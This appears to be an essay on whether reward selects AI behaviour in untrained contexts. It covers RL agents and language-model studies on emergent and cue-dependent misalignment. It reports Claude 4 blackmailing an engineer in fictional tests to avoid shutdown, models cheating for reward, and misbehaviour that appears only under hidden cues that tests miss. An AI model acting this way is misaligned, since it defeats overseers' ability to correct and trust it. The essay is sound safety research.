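Unselected extrapolation has a partial counterpart in biology, the spandrel. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin borrowed this word from architecture in 1979 for traits that exist only as by-products of other traits. Resting a dome on arches unavoidably leaves tapering spaces between the arches. In St Mark's in Venice, mosaics fill these spaces so well that a visitor might think the arches were designed around them. Gould and Lewontin warned biologists not to assume that every trait is an adaptation with a purpose of its own.

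An agent's behaviour in an unvisited state can also be a by-product. The corridor agent goes right in the side room because it uses the same weight there as in the corridor. Training never favoured the move for its own effects, just as no one built the arches to get triangular spaces.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Arches that support a dome always leave spaces, but success in the corridor does not determine what an agent does in the side room. The agent's move there is unavoidable only if we also fix its features and starting values.

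A biological spandrel is also present throughout the animal's life, so natural selection can act against it, or against the trait that produces it, if it does enough harm. A spandrel has therefore at least been compatible with survival. Behaviour in an unvisited state, such as a move in the side room, never affects reward during training, so reward cannot remove it however harmful it would be.

Calling something a spandrel also assumes that it is separate from the trait that selection favoured. Digesting french fries is a case of digestion, not a by-product of it. When a CoinRun agent jumps over an obstacle on its way past a misplaced coin, it is probably using an ability that training favoured because it kept the agent alive. The ability has the same purpose in the new level. Running past the coin is harder to classify, because going right and reaching the coin always went together in training.

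Millikan thinks that spandrels matter little for explaining sophisticated abilities. She finds it barely conceivable that a frog's ability to aim its tongue at flies could be an accident, and far less likely that an animal's ability to behave rationally across many situations could be. Her argument supports the view that competent behaviour in new states draws on selected abilities, but it does not show that the behaviour's target was also selected. The CoinRun agents' skill at avoiding obstacles would be an astonishing coincidence without training, but their preference for the end of the level over the coin need not have been selected.

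A by-product can later acquire a purpose. Biologists use the term "exaptation" for a trait that now serves a use it didn't evolve for. Millikan points out that selection usually goes on to maintain such a trait for its new use, which gives it a new function. The same could happen to the corridor agent if the side-room door opened and training continued. If going right in the side room led to reward, further updates would strengthen that move because of its effects there, and it would then have a selected effect of its own.

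## Can the behaviour itself, or the mechanism behind it, show a purpose?

In selected-effect theories, a behaviour's purpose depends on its history. Two other accounts are based only on the agent as it is now. On the first, an agent has a goal if assuming that goal helps to predict what it does. On the second, the agent must contain a representation of the goal and use it to choose its actions. Neither account requires reward to have selected the behaviour, so on either one an agent could act for a purpose in a state it never visited during training.

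### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described several strategies, or stances, for predicting what a system will do. The physical stance bases its predictions on the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do what would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. As *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) explains, Dennett's view is roughly that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent, and that we can only ask how well modelling it as one works.

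*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so it is easier to use Newton's laws. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical rule "start heating when the temperature is too low" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The go program AlphaGo contained a network that could play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of that network would be a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is short and predicts its moves well.

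### Agent or device?

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. An observer watches a trajectory τ, the sequence of a system's moves, and compares two kinds of explanation. A device follows a fixed rule that links what it senses to what it does. An agent pursues some reward, taking a best action with probability 1 − ε and a different one with probability ε. If the observer initially considers the two kinds equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

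P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

Here p_agt(τ) is the probability of those moves averaged over all the candidate goals and values of ε, and p_dev(τ) is their probability averaged over all the candidate rules. A goal that explains the moves perfectly therefore raises p_agt(τ) less if it is one of many candidates.

They tested the measure in a grid world with four coloured balloons as the possible goals. The devices could sense only the square in front of them and remember only their last move, which still allows about 10¹⁴ different rules. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of several trajectories. A value of x means a probability of e^(−x), so the lower value indicates the better explanation.

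| Trajectory | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Following the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

Taking the slow route to the balloon still counts as the behaviour of an agent, because the balloon was hard to reach and no simple rule would have led there.

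Langosco and colleagues based their definition of goal misgeneralisation on this measure and tested it in a 20-by-20 grid. One policy took the shortest route to the goal's old location after the goal had moved. The negative log-likelihood of its behaviour was 14.1 when modelled as an agent and 30 when modelled as a device. The difference of 15.9 gives odds of about 8 million to 1 (e^15.9) that the policy is an agent, and the reported probability is 0.9999. A second policy knew only one route and moved at random when it started elsewhere. Its negative log-likelihoods were 72 as an agent and 69 as a device. These rounded figures give odds of about 20 to 1 against agency, or a probability of 0.05, compared with the reported 0.07. The measure therefore distinguishes a policy that competently pursues the wrong place from one that lacks the capability to reach the goal.

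However, the researchers generated these trajectories with simple procedures they wrote themselves, not with trained networks. They designed the misdirected procedure to resemble what their trained agents had done in the maze. The test shows that the measure can distinguish the two patterns, but it does not measure the agency of the CoinRun or maze agents.

### Why the answer depends on the observer

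The initial odds between agents and devices matter little when the evidence is as one-sided as it was for the misdirected policy, but the choice of which agents and devices to consider matters much more. In another trajectory that Orseau and colleagues tested, the system headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. When agents had to keep a single goal, this trajectory scored 92.1 as an agent and 64.5 as a device, and the device explanation won because lower scores are better. When agents could occasionally switch goals, the agent score for the same moves fell to 30.3, which reversed the verdict.

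The result also depends on which devices the observer considers. In the test by Langosco and colleagues, devices could not sense their own position, so none of them could store the correct move for each square. Suppose an observer adds a table that contains exactly the misdirected policy's moves and gives it a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. The table's score for the trajectory is ln 1,000, or 6.9, well below the agent's 14.1, so the probability of agency falls from almost 1 to less than 0.001. A prior of 1 in 1,000 might be far too high for such a specific table, but saying so makes the verdict depend on a judgement about which descriptions are simple.

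One could try to avoid this choice by including every computable device and giving shorter programs more weight. But one fairly short program is an interpreter that takes any goal and calculates the best actions for it. As Orseau and colleagues point out, describing an agent as a device therefore never takes a program much longer than that interpreter. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. Including every reward function causes the opposite problem, since any policy is optimal for a reward function that rewards exactly the moves it makes. Every policy then looks like an agent unless complicated reward functions are penalised heavily enough.

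Even with sensible choices, a simple habit can look like a goal. Suppose an observer watches something move right ten times along a straight corridor. The observer considers only one goal, reaching the right-hand end, and only one device, which goes right with a fixed but unknown probability. The sequence has a probability of 1/11 under the agent hypothesis, averaged over all error rates, and also under the device hypothesis, averaged over all fixed probabilities. The probability of agency is therefore 50%, and it would still be 50% after a thousand moves to the right. The two hypotheses predict different moves only where the route to the right-hand end first leads left. This is why the maze agent's trips to the corner are better evidence of a goal than the CoinRun agent's runs to the right.

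*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) drops the comparison with devices and starts from a particular utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. For each level of success an agent could have, the measure finds the policy that reaches that level while otherwise being as random as possible. The score depends on how accurately the best of these policies predicts the observed behaviour. This allows for agents that pursue a goal incompetently, but an agent with a fixed habit of going right would score highly for the goal of reaching the right-hand end of a corridor.

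The calculations also become impractical in larger environments, because the method that Orseau and colleagues used has to work out the best behaviour for every candidate goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that this quickly becomes intractable and that it is generally hard to choose a useful prior over goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the difficulty is partly conceptual. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese or just its protein, and we can always divide the candidates more finely. When several agents respond to one another, predicting one requires a model of how it models the others. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective property and that such scores measure only how well a formal model fits a system.

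Dennett's followers could accept much of this, since the intentional stance was never meant to give an answer independent of the observer. But it also gives observers limited help in predicting behaviour in unvisited states. Watching the agent in the original CoinRun levels doesn't change the relative probabilities an observer assigns to "reach the coin" and "reach the end". Once someone has moved the coin, the observer can use the stance to justify talk of a purpose, but could not have predicted which purpose from the training behaviour alone.

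### Goal signals inside a maze network

Looking inside an agent might reveal a purpose that its behaviour doesn't. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In its training mazes, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

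The researchers collected about 5,200 runs in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. A statistical model that used three distances in the maze predicted the outcome 82.4% of the time, so the choice was not purely random. The straight-line distance from that square to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps along the route. This suggests that the network responded partly to straight-line distance, which is a poor guide to the length of a route through a maze.

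About halfway through the network, one layer has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid out like the maze. Eleven of these channels were active at the location of the cheese. To test whether they affected behaviour, Mini and colleagues replaced their activity with activity recorded in other mazes. This changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

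The researchers then set one of the layer's 32,768 numbers, in a single channel, to a high value. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the place that corresponded to the altered number. The control was incomplete and worked less well for places far from the usual route to the top right. Editing all eleven channels was slightly more effective, and moving the actual cheese was more effective still, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find.

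This is strong evidence that the network represents where the cheese is and uses this to choose its moves, even in mazes where the cheese lies outside the training region. It is less clear whether the signal represents a goal. It could be closer to a perception of where the cheese is, which other parts of the network turn into movement. Subtracting the network's response to cheese often had the same effect as hiding the cheese, which fits this reading. If the signal measured the strength of a desire, we might expect adding the same response to make the agent more likely to seek cheese, but it did not.

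*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that editing a network's activity often pushes the network into internal states it does not normally enter, across a wide range of editing methods. The network's response to such an edit is a kind of extrapolation, and may not show how it works without the edit.

Conversely, researchers can sometimes read information from a network at a point where changing it has no effect. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate grids drawn in text. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the model's internal map from its activity. On average, 82.5% of the model's moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, including 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real map. Many of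 these mistakes may therefore have come from a wrong map rather than the lack of a goal, which behaviour alone would not show. But editing a single layer at the points where the researchers had read the map did not change the model's moves.

### Choosing an action for its predicted result

A planner gives the second account its clearest case. It predicts what each available action would lead to, evaluates the results and picks the action with the best one. In a simple version, it chooses the action a with the highest value of

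Q̂(s, a) = Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) · V̂(s′)

where P̂ is the predicted probability of ending up in state s′ and V̂ is the value the planner gives that state.

Suppose a planner in the unvisited side room sees a dark square on its right and a doorway on its left. It has learned elsewhere that dark squares are usually pits. It values a fall at −10, a return to the corridor at 1 and anything else at 0. If it predicts a 90% chance of a pit on the right and a 10% chance of a way back, going right is worth 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 1 = −8.9. If it predicts an 80% chance that the doorway leads back, going left is worth 0.8, so it goes left.

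The corridor agent whose second weight is −8 would almost always go left here too. But it would go left even if the pit were on that side, whereas the planner would change its move if its predictions changed. No reward depended on the planner's choice in this room, yet we can explain the choice by the result the planner predicted. In this sense the planner acts for a purpose, as does a commuter who takes an unfamiliar turning to get home.

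A defender of selected effects can agree that the planner acts for a purpose, because training kept the planning procedure for what it achieved in other states. But if a planner came about by accident, its actions would have no purpose on the selected-effects account, though they would on the other.

Even if a policy plans, the reward can leave its purpose undetermined. For example, one CoinRun planner could value the coin and another the end of the level, and each would act for its own purpose when the coin moved.

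### Plans in Sokoban

An agent can plan without a separate model built in by a programmer. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and a wrong push can make it unsolvable. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible actions and evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and if those sequences influence what it does.

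Simple classifiers could predict from the network's activity which squares the agent would enter later and which way it would push each box. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate. In some levels, the agent first planned an obvious route that would not work and then replaced it.

To test whether the agent's plans affected its behaviour, the researchers used levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally took the short route. Altering the activity that represented its plan in the network's last layer made it take the long route in 98.8% of attempts, compared with 27.8% for random changes of similar size. When the agent was pushing a box along the route, the figures were 80.6% and 4.1%.

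Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar network:

1. The network marks possible moves next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Learned weights extend these marks one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative signals, which spread back along a blocked route and erase it so that another can form.
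4. Where routes conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

The weights that extend a route encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of a model of its environment. When the researchers erased the stored activity of the 59 channels that hold the routes, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the stored activity of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%.

Both studies include levels unlike any in training. Bush and colleagues give examples of the agent forming plans in levels with extra boxes and targets, walls that appeared and disappeared, or even no player on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues tested a network trained only on 10-by-10 boards on a 40-by-40 level. It solved the level after they multiplied by 1.4 the weights that extend routes, which kept the longer routes stable. The procedure itself worked on the larger board, but the trained weights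 were too weak for such long routes because the training levels had never required them.

The Sokoban results are better evidence of purpose than the cheese signals, because the Sokoban network represents the steps that lead to a target as well as the target's location. But these results come from one game and mostly from one kind of network, whose grid-shaped memory suits the task. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

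### Does training favour agents that seek reward?

If a capable agent does plan, its behaviour in unvisited states depends heavily on what it plans for. Alex Turner, who also supervised the maze study, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) against expecting that goal to be reward itself. He defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without completing its task over completing the task without reward. The post mainly concerns policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment.

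Turner describes an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever the AI puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, which were probably about rubbish and bins. Later the AI learns that the button causes these changes. It has never acted in order to get the button pressed, so Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button. It might even avoid the button, because a press could train it to care about something other than rubbish.

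Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not make reward their main goal, because training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects. He also points to evolution, which selected for genetic fitness without producing people who mainly try to maximise it. He accepts that agents may come to value reward to some degree, but expects it to motivate them less than the task does.

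The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in the comments on the post. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to earn more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training will gradually favour the first policy. Turner's reasoning about red objects requires reward and task to coincide, which Christiano considers an extremely strong condition. Lukas Finnveden gave the example of an AI trained on human ratings, which could almost always do slightly better by working out what the rater would like. Steven Byrnes answered that training favours a policy with slightly higher reward only if other things are equal, and that an AI that already cares about its task might avoid experiences that would change what it cares about.

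Both positions are compatible with the mathematics of training, in which reward can favour a reward-seeker only where reward and task differ in the sampled states. The disagreement is about how often they differ and whether training is sensitive enough for the difference to matter. Earlier experiments suggest that this sensitivity varies. In CoinRun, a difference of roughly 1% of the maximum reward greatly changed what agents pursued, while in some of the grid worlds a similarly small share of informative levels had little effect.

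### Fitness and prior likelihood

The behavioural selection model, with its two components of fitness in training and prior likelihood, can accommodate both sides. The model has no exact formula, but we can illustrate it by giving each motive a weight of

prior probability × e^(k · R)

where R is the average return it earns in training and k represents how strongly training selects. Suppose caring about the task has a prior probability of 90% and seeking reward has 10%, but seeking reward earns 0.01 more. If k is 100, the probability of a reward-seeker rises to 23%. If k is 1,000, it rises to more than 99.9%. If the two earn the same, it stays at 10% however strong the selection is.

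The priors could favour simple motives that work in every situation, because these may need fewer of a network's parameters. But they could also favour narrow drives that apply directly to the current situation, because these may be quicker to act on than a general aim that requires reasoning about the future. An AI might seek reward as a means to many possible long-term aims, so the combined probability of these aims could be substantial even if each is unlikely. The model's fitness term also has to include more than reward, because developers test an AI before release and may retrain or discard one that behaves badly.

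Motives with equal fitness in training can lead to very different behaviour in new situations. The table applies this to Turner's example.

| What the AI seeks | Rubbish on the floor, but no one to press the button | The button within reach |
|---|---|---|
| A clean floor | Puts the rubbish away | Leaves the button alone |
| Reward | Unclear, since nothing it does will earn any | Presses the button |
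| Long-term power, with reward as a means | Does whatever preserves its influence | Presses it only if that is safe and useful |
| Several narrow drives | Depends on which drives the scene triggers | Depends on which drives the scene triggers |

Turner's argument makes the first or last row the most likely, and Christiano's makes the second more likely as AI systems come to understand their training. The behavioural selection model assigns some probability to every row, so it is harder to refute, and its predictions are only as good as the estimates of the priors. The model may also fail if early training has lasting effects. For example, an AI that was penalised for a clumsy form of cheating might never try a subtler form that would have received more reward, so training could not select for it.

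The maze network fits Turner's view fairly well, since it learned to seek cheese and the corner, both of which had accompanied reward. But it is a weak test of the dispute because it had no button to press and no apparent understanding of how it was trained. Christiano's argument applies only to systems with that understanding.

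## Does the argument carry over to language models?

The maze network started from random weights and learned only from mazes. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from a vast amount of text before its developers train it with reward. Reward still cannot favour one behaviour over another in situations that reward training leaves out, but the model's behaviour there starts from what it learned from text rather than from random weights.

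For a language model, the state is the text so far, including any developer instructions, the user's messages, the output of any software tools and everything the model has already written. The action is the next token, a word or part of a word, and the policy gives the probability of each possible token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible texts of 20 tokens, so nearly every conversation soon reaches a state that never occurred in training. As with camera images, it is more useful to ask which kinds of context training included, such as requests for code or tasks that involve tools, than whether it included the exact text.

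### What pretraining contributes

In the first phase, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in books, web pages, computer code and other documents. Developers then turn it into an assistant in the second phase, post-training. They may fine-tune it on example responses, which it learns to imitate, or use reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own responses and receives a reward for each. Most of the experiments below used fine-tuning on examples, but the same argument applies. Two models that assign the same probabilities to every token in the examples fit them equally well, even if they would write different things in other contexts.

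A context that never comes up in post-training may still have been common in pretraining. In that case, training has selected the model's behaviour there for accurate prediction, but not for its consequences. A model that learned from stories in which a threatened AI fights back will tend to continue a similar story the same way. If developers connect the model to an email account, that continuation can include sending real emails.

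In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. In one example, when Claude Opus 4 was given the opening words of a private thought about hiding a secret goal, it wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged this goal. They also mention that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expresses panic while playing Pokémon and that its decisions seem to get worse when it does, so reward is unlikely to explain the panic. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour this account explains.

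A more direct test varies the documents a model is trained on before post-training and keeps the post-training the same. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles they were meant to follow, then fine-tuned them. Models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on the documents. The two corridor agents with different second weights differed for the same reason, and Brown and Young found that early goals persisted in their maze agents. However, the meaning of the documents helped to predict the result, whereas the corridor agents' second weights were arbitrary numbers.

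### What models learned from insecure code

Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that fine-tuning on one kind of bad behaviour can produce many others, an effect they call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and tests several remedies. In that experiment, the training examples were requests for Python code, answered with code that contained security flaws. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not mention them.

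The researchers then asked the fine-tuned models about unrelated matters, such as how to make money quickly. They sometimes praised Nazis, lied or gave dangerous medical advice, although the training examples had shown none of this. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers to about 20% of the questions. When the researchers changed the prompts to resemble the coding tasks, the figure rose to 65%.

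In control experiments, models fine-tuned on secure code did not become broadly misaligned, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. The insecure code alone therefore did not determine how the models generalised. Marks and colleagues suggest that training makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give the responses in the training examples. Someone who secretly adds flaws to code is more likely to be malicious than someone who supplies them for a lesson. This association comes from pretraining, since the fine-tuning examples contain nothing about Nazis or medicine.

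The same idea explains a less sinister case. A model fine-tuned on archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38, which was true only between 1876 and 1889. A rule that used old names for birds and modern facts for everything else would have fitted the training examples equally well.

In a December 2025 paper on what they call weird generalisation, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format, and the model behaved normally when a question didn't ask for it. When Dubiński and colleagues asked such models for their name in that format, 31% of the answers were Hitler. The models also gave misaligned answers to 11% of general questions that asked for the format.

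In all these cases, the models' behaviour in the untrained contexts was extrapolation that training had not selected, but it followed a recognisable pattern and went far beyond the examples.

### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Developers might try to prevent emergent misalignment by mixing the bad examples with good ones, or by training on good examples afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues found that both methods worked in ordinary contexts but that some misalignment remained when a prompt resembled the bad examples.

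For one experiment, the researchers wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other dishes were harmless. For others, they combined the insecure code with helpful conversations, and the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python text. They asked each model eight general questions, with and without a cue, and sampled 100 answers to each. The table shows some of the results.

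| Fine-tuning data | Model | Misaligned answers without a cue | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | GPT-4o | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three selected questions about the sea or seafood |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversations | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
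| Insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | GPT-4o | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code requested for legitimate purposes | GPT-4.1 | Near zero | 7.1% |

The result in the last row changes the earlier conclusion about the control experiment. GPT-4.1 did give misaligned answers after training on code requested for teaching, but only when the question also mentioned preparing material for a class. GPT-4o hardly showed this effect, at a rate of 0.3%.

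Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning changes both a model's general tendencies and its tendencies in particular contexts, and that the remedies mainly reverse the general change. The corridor agent's two features show how this could happen. Suppose the first feature is 1 in every prompt, the second is 1 only in prompts that involve code, and the logistic function of the weighted sum gives the probability of a misaligned answer. Insecure code has both features, so training on it raises both weights equally. Ordinary conversation has only the first feature, so training on good conversations lowers only the first weight.

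| Stage of training | First weight | Second weight | Misaligned in ordinary prompts | Misaligned in code prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −5 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| After insecure code | −1 | 4 | 27% | 95% |
| After good conversations | −5 | 4 | 0.7% | 27% |
| After many more good conversations | −9 | 4 | 0.01% | 0.7% |

By the third stage, the problem no longer shows in ordinary prompts. More conversations still reduce it in code prompts, because the first weight affects those too, but they do not correct the second weight. A real network has far more than two features, and this account does not explain some of the results that Dubiński and colleagues found. On some questions, for example, adding more insecure code to the mixture made misaligned answers less common.

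A third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds to each training example an instruction that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. For the Hitler examples, the researchers used "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Nine of ten models fine-tuned this way hardly ever gave their name as Hitler when tested without the instruction, but did so almost every time when tested with it, far more often than models trained without inoculation.

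Prompts that did not match the training instruction could also bring the persona back, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often did. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", models that differed only in their random seeds ranged from never calling themselves Hitler to doing so in up to 90% of answers. A different inoculation instruction worked much better, and only wording very similar to it brought the behaviour back. These differences make it hard to predict which contexts will bring back unwanted behaviour.

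Methods closer to those used for commercial models reduced the problem but did not remove it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using prompts that included an instruction to do so. When the test prompts included the same instruction, the model gave misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the training answers cut the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%.

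None of these experiments used reinforcement learning, but Dubiński and colleagues describe a study that did. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic took models that had learned to cheat to get reward and gave them safety training based on human feedback in conversations. The misalignment disappeared in tests that resembled conversations, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the models acted more independently. Rewarding the models for good behaviour in conversations had not fully corrected their behaviour in a kind of context where the safety training gave no rewards.

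### Deliberately shaping behaviour in new contexts

The same gap affected Claude 4. In fictional tests, it sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considers whether training had accidentally encouraged this, and concludes that the main cause was a lack of relevant safety training. Almost all of the model's safety training had consisted of ordinary conversations without tools, so in these tests it relied on what it had learned in pretraining about how such stories go. In one test, it misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

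Kutasov and colleagues measured the average rate of misconduct across tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. They first tried fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios much like these tests, with responses that avoided the misconduct.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with good actions | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
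| Scenarios like the tests, with good actions and ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More scenarios of the same kind, with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and Claude only had to discuss it. None of these examples gave the model itself a chance to blackmail anyone, yet training on them worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like the tests. The advice training also did best on a separate, broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. Training on near-copies of the tests lowered the test scores but did not reduce misconduct on held-out audits.

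The benefit depended on the quality of the advice. In the final step of preparing the examples, Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. When the researchers skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training. The benefit therefore came more from the reasons in the responses than from the kind of context.

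Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In separate experiments, the improvement from constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This supports the idea that behaviour comes from pretraining where safety training has gaps, because changing how the model predicts AI characters will act changed its own behaviour in those gaps.

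Reward can similarly affect behaviour in situations unlike those where it was given. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues compared two OpenAI models whose reinforcement learning was the same for 95% of the computation. For the other 5%, one model continued standard training, while the other was rewarded for traits such as honesty and caution in conversations about health. The second model did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, and 14 of the improvements were statistically significant. On impossible coding tasks, its score for not cheating was 40.0%, compared with 13.6% for the first model.

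The results depended on the reward as well as the conversations. In another experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues used conversations from many fields. Rewarding good traits improved the model significantly on seven of ten tests, while rewarding general helpfulness in the same conversations improved it significantly on none. The rewards for health conversations changed behaviour elsewhere without selecting it, as practice in the corridor did.

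Lindsey (2026) is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey said that alignment training often generalises poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is an overall assessment, not an experimental result, but it fits the failure of the near-copies. *Teaching Claude Why* shows that good generalisation is possible, though several reasonable-looking methods tested in the same research did not achieve it.

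### Do developers select what reward did not?

Developers compare training methods by testing the resulting models, often in contexts that the training left out, and keep the methods that work best. If they keep a method because its models refused to blackmail anyone in the tests, those refusals help to explain why later models also refuse. Behaviour in untrained contexts would then be partly selected after all, by developers comparing one model with another.

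This objection is correct but incomplete, and the behavioural selection model allows for it. Kutasov and colleagues chose methods this way, using tests that differed from the training data, and Anthropic applied the resulting techniques to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards. AI can now do some of the selecting too. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude searched for ways to train other models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour and found fixes that improved the target benchmarks for all ten.

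The tests add to the states that the process visits. No training update depends on what the model does in a test, but whether the model is released may depend on it. The original argument then applies to training and testing together. Two models that behave alike in every training context and every test have the same chance of release, whatever they would do elsewhere. Evolutionary methods have the same limit.

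Choosing among finished models is also a much coarser form of selection than training. Picking one of 32 candidates provides at most five bits of information, enough to answer five yes-or-no questions about how a model should behave, and picking one of 1,024 provides at most ten bits. A well-chosen method can still change behaviour in many contexts at once, but the tests cannot check each of those changes separately.

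If good behaviour in tested contexts predicts good behaviour in untested ones, selection would affect the untested contexts indirectly. Jagadeesh and colleagues gave a range of OpenAI models many alignment tests and found that scores on different tests were only weakly related. The average rank correlation was 0.107, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same ranking. This was more than chance would produce, so there may be some general tendency to behave well, but a model's rank on one test is usually a poor predictor of its rank on another. Some tests are more informative, such as a test of deception that had a correlation of 0.84 with a combined score for the good traits.

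Selection by tests can also favour the wrong thing, as reward did in CoinRun. A model that behaves well everywhere and a model that behaves well only without a particular cue will both pass tests that lack the cue. Dubiński and colleagues put general questions to a version of GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code. It gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time when the questions were asked in the ordinary way, and 25% of the time when they included the coding cue. A developer who relied on the ordinary questions would have had almost no reason to reject the model.

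Dubiński and colleagues think that someone who did not know about the bad training data would be unlikely to guess the cues, and that searching all possible prompts may be impractical. Few testers would think to ask a model about boredom on a fishing trip. Testers who do ask the right question can still miss rare behaviour. If a model gives a misaligned answer 0.41% of the time, a sample of 100 answers has a 66% chance of containing none, but a million conversations with the same cue would contain about 4,100 misaligned answers.

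Developers can change how they train later models after a problem appears, as Anthropic did when its tests found the blackmail in Claude 4. A context that nobody tested for one model can therefore affect how its successors are selected. This doesn't help with the first model to meet a new context, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cannot rule out harmful actions in situations the tests did not cover. What a model does in those situations depends on its pretraining and on how its later training generalises, and neither reward nor any developer's choice has yet depended on that behaviour.
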